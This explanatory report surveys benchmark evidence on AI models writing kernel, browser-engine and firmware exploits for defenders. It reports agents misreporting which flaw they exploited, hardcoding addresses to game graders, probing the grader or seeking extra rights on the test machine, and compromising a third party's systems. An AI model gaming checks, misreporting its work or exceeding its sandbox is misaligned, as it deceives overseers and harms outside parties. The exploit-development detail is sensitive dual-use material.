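# Can frontier AI models write working exploits for current operating systems and firmware? The evidence and what it means for defence

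## What a working exploit is and when a target counts as current

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to gain access that the software's security rules forbid. Exploits for modern operating systems take rare skill to write, and they sell for high prices. The security company Trend Micro offered $20,000 at its May 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest to anyone who could take over an up-to-date Red Hat Linux workstation from an ordinary user account. The prize for doing the same was $30,000 on Windows 11 and $60,000 on macOS.

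Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now do a growing part of this work. They act as agents, using tools such as a command line to work through many steps on their own. In October 2026 an OpenAI system wrote working exploits for 948 separate flaws in the Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The evidence for other systems is thinner. It is also easy to misread, because "exploit" can mean anything from a crash to complete control of a machine, and "current" also has several meanings.

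### From a bug to a working exploit

Suppose a hotel clerk keeps a paper ledger with a line for each guest. Each line has a box for the guest's name and, next to it, a box listing the doors the guest's key may open. Guests write their own names, but only the clerk may fill in the list of doors.

The name box is too small, so a long name runs over into the next box, which holds the list of doors. Only the clerk may write in that box, but a guest can now write there by giving a long name. That makes the mistake a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a security rule. If the next box held the breakfast order instead, the mistake would be a harmless bug that gave some guests the wrong breakfast.

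A proof of concept is an input or program that shows a vulnerability is real. Many only crash the program. For example, a name too long for its field may overwrite nearby memory and cause a crash, which proves the flaw exists but doesn't give an attacker unauthorised access.

With practice, an attacker can make a buffer overflow write a chosen value over a pointer that determines which code the program runs next. This is an exploit primitive, a limited power from which a full exploit is built. It may be useless on its own, because the attacker does not know the address of the code they want to run. If a second flaw leaks part of the program's memory, the attacker can read the address there, write it over the pointer and run that code. The working exploit is the whole sequence, from the input that causes the overflow to the execution of the code the attacker chose.

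Many real vulnerabilities never become working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found. One is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. It lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and the team thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The other is a memory flaw in a program that runs virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one), which the model tried and failed to exploit.

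Academic work on the Linux kernel supports the same division into steps. In *SoK* (2026), Hu, Ding and colleagues analysed 121 public exploits for 102 kernel vulnerabilities and divided each exploit into three phases. First, an internal error corrupts memory. The attacker then turns the corruption into a primitive, and finally uses the primitive to achieve a goal such as full control or stolen data. A model can be good at the first phase and poor at the other two, as models roughly were until early 2026.

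The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating flaws, has somewhat blurred the distinction. Earlier versions separated "proof of concept" from "functional" code. According to the definitions preserved in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, proof-of-concept code "may require substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker", while functional code works in most situations where the flaw is exploitable. The newer scale has no "functional" grade. It rates flaws by whether anyone has reported attacks or made tools that simplify them, so a published exploit that works well can be labelled "proof of concept" until either happens.

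Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that most earlier benchmarks for AI models stopped at the proof of concept. Those benchmarks therefore measured whether a model could reach a flaw, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. The benchmark paper *ExploitGym* sets a stricter standard, requiring the exploit to run code with privileges that the target's security model should have denied it.

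### Where the attacker starts and who knows of the flaw

Two kinds of exploit recur throughout the evidence. Local privilege escalation takes an attacker from an ordinary user account to full control of the same machine. On Linux, the account with full control is named "root", so reports often call these root exploits. Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own code on a machine over a network. It does not always give full control, because the code may run with only the limited rights of the program the attacker broke into.

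The difference matters a good deal for risk because a local exploit is no use to someone without a foothold on the machine. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's 948 Linux cases, all of which require an attacker who can already run code as an unprivileged user. Attackers do get such footholds, for example through a stolen password or a malicious app, but the local exploit doesn't provide one.

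A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is publicly known and has a fix, but many systems may not have installed it. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous, because attackers can use the fix to locate the vulnerability.

An exploit for a fully updated system will nearly always rely on a zero-day, because the updates have closed the flaws that have fixes. One exception is a flaw that becomes public before its fix is ready. Tests built on old, repaired flaws instead measure how well a model can attack outdated machines.

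### Kernels and firmware

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and hardware to programs and enforces the rules about what each user may do. Whoever controls the kernel controls every account and file on the machine.

Firmware is the software stored in a device or chip that starts it and runs its hardware. A computer's boot firmware runs first, then hands control to the operating system. The Ubuntu project, which produces a popular version of Linux, describes the security of its 26.04 release as a "chain of trust from firmware to user space", where user space means ordinary programs. An attacker who controls a link near the start of that chain can undermine what comes after it.

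For routers and cameras, "firmware" usually means the device's entire software package, which often includes a small Linux system. A result for a router's firmware is therefore weak evidence about a laptop's boot firmware.

### The main mitigations

A mitigation is a built-in defence that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Four of them come up again and again.

- Randomised memory layout moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places. The kernel's version is KASLR (kernel address space layout randomisation), which picks a new location at every start, so an exploit must first discover where things are, as Ubuntu's *Kernel protections* explains. The hotel's equivalent is to renumber all the rooms each morning.
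- A stack canary is a secret value that sits beside sensitive data in memory. The program checks it before relying on that data and stops if the value has changed, much as a clerk might check a wax seal between the name box and the door box.
- Non-executable memory keeps data from running as code. The hotel's staff follow their own handbook and never obey instructions that a guest has written on a slip.
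- A sandbox confines a risky program, such as the part of a browser that handles web pages, so that taking it over does not give access to the rest of the machine. A hotel can hold its noisy parties in a separate annex with its own desk.

Randomised layout and canaries both depend on a secret, and Cook (2017) notes that each stops protecting the system once its secret leaks. Attackers therefore combine flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe the ability to write to kernel memory as "blind" under KASLR until a second flaw lets the attacker read that memory.

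None of these defences stops every attack. Hu and colleagues assessed 51 defences of the Linux kernel and judged 31 bypassable or obsolete, and the other 20 relatively secure. An AI model can therefore defeat some defences by using gaps that human exploit writers already know, without inventing a new method.

### What "current" means, and three questions to ask

A target counts as current here if it is the newest release at the time of the test, with its default defences on. This is close to the standard that human contestants have to meet. Trend Micro's Pwn2Own rules call for the latest, fully patched version of each operating system, normally in its default configuration, and entrants must defeat its protections. Three questions then apply to every later result:

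1. Was the target current?
2. Were the default defences on?
3. Did something other than the agent confirm success?

The "newest" version of a system can be newer than what most people run. Help Net Security describes OpenAI's October target as the latest Linux kernel, on machines with a stock desktop system, and Hardwareluxx specifies that it was a development version from the middle of that month. Some flaws in development code may never reach a finished release, while others will have been on ordinary machines for years. The tasks in *ExploitGym*, by contrast, come from vulnerabilities that maintainers have already fixed, so a success there is real but the target is deliberately out of date.

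Linux has no single default set of defences. The kernel's developers want protections to be effective, on by default and without any effect on speed, but according to *Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, it is uncommon to meet all the goals at once. Each distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Ubuntu or Debian) makes its own choices. Hu and colleagues found unsuitable settings in four of the ten distributions they surveyed, and four effective protections that distributions underused. A defence can also be on and still not protect against a particular flaw. In an example Carlini and colleagues give from FreeBSD, a relative of Linux used on servers, one might have expected from the source code that a canary would block the attack, and only the attempt to write an exploit showed that it did not.

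The question about confirmation is included because agents misreport their work. In an early OpenAI run, agents claimed 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of these had reached root through a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use, Help Net Security reports, and OpenAI then added an independent check. The agents' mistake about how they gained control matters if the purpose is to learn whether a particular flaw is dangerous.

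Such a check, separate from the agent's own report, is called a verifier. Security researcher Heelan (2026) gives a simple example in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. The program under attack could not normally open a network connection, so any connection from it meant the exploit had worked. At Pwn2Own, the organiser decides in advance which protected information the entrant must retrieve.

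### Exploit writing before April 2026

In May 2025, models were helping to find flaws, and humans did most of the remaining work. Heelan had found a vulnerability by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and tested whether OpenAI's model o3 could find it too. The model had no tools. It received about 12,000 lines of code in each of 100 runs and found the known flaw once. Its other answers included a report of a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*; CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued vulnerabilities).

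There was about one real finding for every fifty false ones, and it took an expert to tell them apart. The real finding from o3 was a bug report, not an exploit, but Heelan learned from it that the fix already proposed for the earlier flaw was insufficient.

Bug-finding improved quickly after that. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) recalls that most AI-written vulnerability reports to open-source projects in 2025 were "slop", but that those from early 2026 usually identified a real bug, though they were often wrong about how exploitable it was.

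Exploit writing lagged behind vulnerability discovery. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser within two weeks. They then asked the model to exploit them and to prove it had succeeded by reading and writing a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. Both worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which would have contained them in the real Firefox. The flaws were new and the success check was sound, but the target did not have all its normal defences.

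Other tests of Opus 4.6 gave similar results. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that the model had a near-zero success rate at autonomous exploit development in Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic also ran it once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The model caused well over a hundred basic crashes but reached the middle of a five-step severity scale only once, and never took full control. Cheng and colleagues report that it succeeded on 15 of 898 tasks in *ExploitGym*, with mitigations off and two hours per task. An outside company did get Opus 4.6 to exploit a FreeBSD flaw, but with human guidance rather than autonomously.

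One result from January 2026 does not fit this picture well. Heelan gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and switched on several modern defences. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus 4.5 solved four. The hardest scenario combined randomised layout, non-executable memory and a sandbox with several other protections. GPT-5.2's successful run on it took just over three hours and cost about $50.

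The most likely explanation is the size of the target. QuickJS has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines of Chrome or Firefox, and Heelan warned that success on QuickJS did not prove the models would succeed on those engines. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the defences rather than on new ways to break them. So "near zero" was fair for large, hardened programs in early 2026 but too low for small ones. Heelan was "almost certain" that the same models could produce working exploits for many routers and cameras in under a week, but the QuickJS experiment did not test that prediction about firmware.

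Heelan also complained that nobody had published the results of a laboratory spending a very large budget on a hard, real target such as the Linux kernel, and asked for the number of exploits even if it was zero. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was the first sign that the number would be above zero. When the company repeated its Firefox experiment with the new model, the number of working exploits rose from two to 181.

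## How tests check that an exploit worked

A count such as 181 depends on what the verifier accepts as a success. The usual check is to hide something that only a successful attacker could obtain, then see whether the agent can produce it. Security contests have long used this method under the name "capture the flag", and AI tests also call the hidden item a "flag".

### Flags and judges

The largest public test of this kind is *ExploitGym*. Of its 898 vulnerabilities, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages) and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it. It doesn't normally get the fix. A task then runs like this:

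1. The test software creates a random string, the flag, and stores it where the agent has no right to read it.
2. The agent writes an exploit and runs it against a separate target that holds the flag. If the target crashes, the agent can reset it and try again.
3. An exploit that gains the forbidden access can read the flag, and the agent submits what it read.
4. If the flag is correct, a second AI model acts as judge. It goes through the full record of the agent's work and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw.

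A test can put a new secret string, for each run, in a file that the model can't read without breaking into the system. A model that reports the string has got in, but it may have used a different flaw from the one the test was meant to check.

Linux can make a program "root" within a confined area while denying it any power outside, and a poorly designed test might count that as full control. For its kernel tasks, *ExploitGym* therefore puts the flag on a disk that such a program cannot open. It also blocks most internet access so that agents can't look up a published exploit.

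Mythos Preview captured 226 flags with two hours per task. The judge ruled that 69 of those captures used some other flaw, which left 157 successes. Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags, of which the judge rejected 21, leaving 15. Mythos Preview therefore captured about six times as many flags as Opus 4.6 and had about ten times as many successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, nearly as many as Mythos Preview, but the judge accepted only 120 of them.

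A maintainer judging how urgent a particular flaw is needs the lower count. The higher count is closer to the risk from attackers, who can use any flaw that works. Agents that strayed from the assigned flaw had usually noticed a more powerful one nearby. More rarely, they decided the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another. These other flaws may not be zero-days, because the targets are old versions and the models may know of flaws that maintainers have since fixed.

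The judge can also make mistakes. Two researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. A judge using GPT-5.5 agreed with them on every run, and one using Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The Opus 4.6 judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits it should have rejected, both of which exploited an unrelated flaw. Most models' runs went to both judges, and humans settled the disagreements, but only the Opus 4.6 judge assessed the runs of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. At its overall error rate of two in 58, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the overall result.

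### Results by target, with defences off and on

The table gives the two-hour results with defences off. The last column shows how many successes each model could repeat with standard defences on.

| Model | Flags | Successes | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
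| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kernel was the hardest target. GPT-5.5 exploited 11% of the kernel flaws and Mythos Preview 6%, and no other model exploited more than one. All programs share the kernel's memory, so activity elsewhere on the machine disturbs the layout that an exploit relies on. Many kernel flaws also depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. A small change in version or settings can break an exploit, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

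Mythos Preview led on the other two targets but trailed GPT-5.5 on the kernel. With one attempt per task, a difference of ten is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was better at kernels. Mythos Preview also received an extra file of instructions, so the two models didn't have quite the same help.

GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, including the failures. That comes to roughly $31,000 for the whole benchmark, or $260 for each working exploit.

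The researchers then switched on the standard defences and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. For the kernel, these were KASLR and a limit on user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets ordinary users reach more of the kernel's code. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 25 ordinary programs, 17 V8 flaws and 3 kernel flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 10 ordinary programs, 3 V8 flaws and 8 kernel flaws. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 2 ordinary programs and 1 kernel flaw, and the remaining models succeeded on none.

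Across all models, a third of the kernel successes survived (12 of 36), compared with 23% for V8 and 15% for ordinary programs. The higher kernel rate may not mean that kernel exploits are more robust, because the sample is small and nearly all the kernel successes came from the two strongest models, which were also the best at getting past defences. KASLR and the namespace limit are also only part of a modern kernel's protection. Several of the bypasses that *ExploitGym* describes use techniques that human researchers had already published, which fits the earlier evidence that models exploit known gaps.

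The second run left out tasks that a model had failed the first time. The model might have solved some of them on another try, so the second run may slightly understate success with defences on.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had a separate run with six hours per task. The extra time made almost no difference to Opus 4.6, which levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes. It helped Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks well after two hours and had reached no clear plateau by the end. Together, the seven models solved about 190 different tasks in their two-hour runs, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. The researchers didn't give GPT-5.5 the longer limit because of the cost, although it had run out of time on 36% of its tasks, compared with 24% for Mythos Preview.

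### What a failure means

A captured flag proves that an exploit worked, but a missing flag has several possible explanations, one of which is that some of the flaws can't be exploited at all. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports an estimate by the benchmark's researchers that 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code with defences off. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with its raw score of 17%.

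Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and its records show that it often judged a flaw unexploitable and stopped early. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

The companies' safety filters were off during these runs. When the researchers restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had used any tools. The scores therefore measure what the models could do for someone who had special access or had bypassed the filters, which is much more than an ordinary customer would have got.

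### A ladder of 16 capabilities

A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to an agent that never triggered the flaw and to one that stopped just short of taking control. To separate them, Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divided the exploitation of V8 into 16 capabilities and checked each one separately. The capabilities fall into five levels:

- reaching the faulty code (two capabilities)
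- triggering the flaw, for example by causing a crash (three)
- building exploit primitives inside V8's own sandbox, which walls off the memory that a web page's data occupies (four)
- reading and writing memory outside that sandbox, and discovering the secret addresses that randomised layout hides (five)
- taking control of the program and running the attacker's own code (two)

The test uses 41 known V8 flaws with the normal defences on. The agent gets the fix but no proof of concept, whereas *ExploitGym* provides a proof of concept but not the fix. The agent has 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by one use of a tool, and three separate runs at each flaw.

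The grading uses no judge model. The grader checks that an agent has triggered the flaw by running the agent's program on both the vulnerable and repaired versions of V8 and comparing the results. It checks that an exploit can read forbidden memory by putting a random number at a random address, giving the exploit that address and seeing whether it returns the number. For the top capability, the grader picks a random name and checks that the exploit has attached it to the running program, which JavaScript alone cannot do. The grader repeats these checks three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit must pass every time.

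Repeating the test with a changed layout was useful because an agent could otherwise discover an address once, paste it into its program as a fixed value and pass. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions with fixed addresses, some leaked and some guessed, and none earned credit. Their audit also recorded 19 cases of agents trying to inspect the grader or gain extra rights on the test machine. Earlier prototypes were easier to cheat because an agent could read the grader's secrets from the disk, or fake a crash by ending the program with the same code that a crash produces.

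Containment matters as much as grading. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems.

All nine models in the study reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, which was fairly easy because they had been given the fix. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws. Cheng and colleagues count 21 when they include a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted the model to continue or finish. GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 13 flaws and escaped the sandbox on two. It ran its own code on one flaw, and only when the researchers used it through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives on 16 flaws, more than GPT-5.5, but never escaped the sandbox.

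The gap between the two leaders is much wider here than on the larger benchmark, where GPT-5.5 had three quarters as many successes as Mythos Preview. The defences probably explain most of the difference. On *ExploitGym*'s own V8 tasks, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 38 successes to 27 with the defences off, and by 17 to 3 with them on. A test with defences off can therefore make two models look similar when only one is much of a threat to a protected target.

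Mythos Preview's runs were expensive, at about $204 each. It made three runs at every flaw tested, so the total cost works out to about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited.

### Why a browser engine is indirect evidence

V8 is among the best-defended programs in wide use, but it is not an operating system. An attacker who takes over V8 controls roughly one browser tab. To control the machine, they must still escape the browser's outer sandbox and then gain higher privileges. The test ran V8 on its own instead of inside a complete copy of Chrome. The attacker also starts from a web page, whereas the attacker in a kernel test already has an account on the machine.

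Some of the skill should carry over from browser engines to kernels, because kernel exploits also turn corrupted memory into primitives and have to overcome randomised layout. But the models' ranking changes with the target. In the same benchmark, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 on V8 flaws and lost by 12 to 22 on kernel flaws. A high score on a browser engine is a reason to test a model on kernels, but it can't replace that test, and it is even weaker evidence about firmware.

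Lee and Brumley also don't test two things that matter to a real attacker: whether an exploit works when the target's exact version is uncertain, and whether an agent can turn the exploit into a tool that avoids detection.

### Anthropic's Firefox and crash tests

The Firefox comparison has similar limits. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two, but these figures count successful attempts, so 181 exploits does not mean 181 separate vulnerabilities. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values a program is using, but did not complete an exploit.

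Carlini and colleagues again left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, and the next version of Firefox had already fixed the flaws. The experiment is convincing as a comparison between two models, because the difference is far too large to be luck. It provides little information about attacks on an up-to-date Firefox.

Anthropic's five-tier crash test is harder in one respect, because the model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is complete control over which code the program runs next. Opus 4.6 got no higher than tier 3. On the same roughly 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten programs.

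All ten programs were fully patched, so the model couldn't have just remembered a published flaw, which makes the result more impressive than it looks next to the 181 for Firefox. Still, tier 5 is one step short of a working exploit, because the attacker has not yet run useful code to gain forbidden access. The model also succeeded at only one in every 700 entry points, although it had only one run at each. The targets were ordinary open-source programs, and the scale has no tier for taking over the operating system they run on.

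### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

By June 2026, sceptics were arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on several security benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to test this claim. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

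The confusion had two causes. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others used older tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so the better model could not score much higher.

The review is not fully independent of the results above, because much of the jump in the index comes from *ExploitGym*, ExploitBench and two other tests. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on *ExploitGym* and ExploitBench itself, although Cheng and colleagues state that the ExploitBench researchers checked the results and transcripts afterwards. The index is best understood as a careful summary of the public scores, so any errors in those scores would affect it too.

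Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after the model's release to selected partners. But Anthropic had offered those partners up to $100 million in credits for its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

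The model seemed to raise fewer false alarms overall than its predecessors. This may be partly because it is good at exploiting flaws, and successfully exploiting a suspected flaw shows that the flaw is real.

### Scores since June

Newer models score much higher, but the test conditions have changed too. The table combines the original two-hour results with figures from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* and from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 for security work.

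| Model | ExploitGym score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | *ExploitGym*, two hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | *ExploitGym*, two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | *ExploitGym*, two hours |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 25.95% | Neowin |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Neowin |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI, no six-hour limit |
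| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI, no six-hour limit |

The two Fable scores come from the Mythos versions of those models, which have fewer safeguards.

GPT-5.5 appears twice, and its second score is almost double its first. The model had the same name both times, so much of the apparent progress since May must come from more generous testing. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without the time limit, so the fairest comparison is between those two, and it shows a gain of 12 percentage points. If about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, GPT-6 Astra's score is roughly two thirds of the maximum possible.

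OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. For each of the 41 flaws, it used the flaw to run its own code in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70%, but those two scores include credit for partial progress, so they are not the share of flaws each model fully exploited.

OpenAI warns that memory may have inflated the perfect score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw. It then recalled a different, published flaw in the same old version of V8, exploited that and got full credit. Lee and Brumley had argued that their automatic checks removed the need for a judge to confirm that an exploit used the intended flaw. This case is a counterexample, because their final check proves that the attacker's code ran but not which flaw let it run.

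One way to check that an exploit uses the assigned flaw is to repair that flaw and run the exploit again. If it still works, it must have used something else. OpenAI added this kind of check to SEC-bench Pro, another benchmark of JavaScript engines, after finding that the public grader could not reliably identify which flaw a submission had triggered. An AI agent does the check, so it still depends partly on a model's judgement.

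OpenAI also built a new version of ExploitBench to reduce how much models could rely on recalling their training data. It uses 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. Agents had to run code in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% in a run that hit fewer of the test's limits.

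The fall from 100% to 39% reflects more than memorisation. Official Chrome releases are harder targets than V8 alone, and some of the new flaws may not be exploitable under the test's rules. The new score also seems to be an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number, whereas the older score took the best of five. Still, 39% is the better guide to how the model would handle a newly published flaw. During the same test, GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits, which recall of published flaws can't explain.

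Irregular, an outside company, tested the same two OpenAI models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". These rates combine results for several kinds of target, so they don't show how often the models succeed against operating systems or firmware alone.

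GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's strongest model for this work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes those two successors as the company's most capable released models for cybersecurity. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This is a problem for any test of this kind, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

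## How help, retries and prior knowledge change the scores

Claude Opus 4.6 exploited one of the 193 Linux kernel flaws in *ExploitGym*. In another kernel hacking test, the same model succeeded on 23 of 25 Linux tasks. Both tests gave it a proof of concept and had a sound verifier, so both scores are valid. The second test required less and gave the model more help, so either score alone is a very misleading measure of its ability.

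### What KEX-bench asks for

The second test is KEX-bench, which Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. It has 45 tasks based on 40 publicly known flaws, 20 in Linux and 20 in Windows. Each task requires one exploit primitive instead of a complete exploit.

Of the 25 Linux tasks, nine require the agent to find the kernel's secret location in memory. Six require it to redirect the kernel to an address specified by the test, six to read protected memory and four to overwrite it. All 20 Windows tasks require the agent to write a particular value to a particular address in the kernel's memory. An attacker who can do this can often go on to take full control, but the test stops before that.

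Each task runs in isolated virtual machines with an old, vulnerable kernel. For Linux, the test software starts a clean machine for every attempt and runs the agent's program from an ordinary account. For Windows, one machine runs the target and another runs a debugger, a tool for inspecting running software, so the agent can study the target even after it crashes. The agent has no web search and gets 200 tool calls for a Linux task and 300 for a Windows task.

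The verifier checks the state of the kernel rather than relying on the agent's account of what happened. For a Windows task, it picks a random address and value. The agent passes only if that value appears at that address, and it gets no credit for a crash. The researchers tested their Linux verifiers on 104 cases that should fail, including faked output and old answers replayed after a restart. The verifiers rejected all of them and accepted four genuine exploits. The researchers did not run an equivalent test on the Windows verifier.

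### Results with and without a proof of concept

In the harder version of KEX-bench, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. The easier version adds a proof of concept. The table shows how many tasks some of the tested combinations of model and coding tool solved in one attempt. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, and OpenCode is one that works with models from many companies.

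| Model and software | Linux, without | Linux, with | Windows, without | Windows, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 14 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 7 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode | 4 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 5 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
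| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across all 11 combinations, the proof of concept raised the success rate from 7.5% to 22.8%. It helps agents trigger the flaw, and it also helps with the later steps by showing how the relevant parts of memory fit together. Triggering the flaw wasn't the main obstacle for the stronger models on Linux. Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 triggered a kernel fault on 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but built the required primitive on 14, and GPT-5.4 triggered a fault on 17 but built the primitive on five.

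The higher scores are therefore the better guide to risk once a proof of concept for a flaw is public, and the lower scores when only the fix is public.

The software around the model also affects its score. Given a proof of concept, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, with the same prompt, tools and call limit. On the ten tasks it solved only in Claude Code, it made about twice as many tool calls in OpenCode and hit the limit six times. On Windows, however, it did slightly better in OpenCode.

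Reminders during a run also have mixed effects. In some of their V8 runs, Lee and Brumley had the test software remind the model to submit its work or to keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical failures. Using Codex barely changed how far GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox, but it cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10.

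Several differences could explain why Opus 4.6 did so much better on KEX-bench than on *ExploitGym*'s kernel tasks. KEX-bench asked for a primitive, which is only part of an exploit, and supplied the patch. Jang and colleagues also chose flaws that suited the primitive, whereas many of *ExploitGym*'s kernel flaws come from automated crash reports and may not be exploitable at all. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't known which mattered most.

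### The gap between Linux and Windows

The Windows and Linux halves of the benchmark differ in too many ways for Jang and colleagues to conclude from the table that Windows is much harder for AI models to attack than Linux. Every Windows task, but no Linux task, requires a controlled write to a chosen address. Agents could read the Linux source code, but for Windows they had to work from the compiled program. The virtual machines, analysis tools, verifiers and call limits also differed.

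The call limit probably explains only a small part of the gap. Of the failed Windows runs with a proof of concept, 15.5% had used at least 90% of their calls. The researchers reran five of the failures with a limit of 600 calls and revised instructions. Only one succeeded, on call 317.

A fair comparison of the operating systems would need the same primitive, similar tools and similarly difficult flaws on both. KEX-bench does show that some models can build a kernel primitive on Windows, usually when they start from a proof of concept.

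### How much retries help

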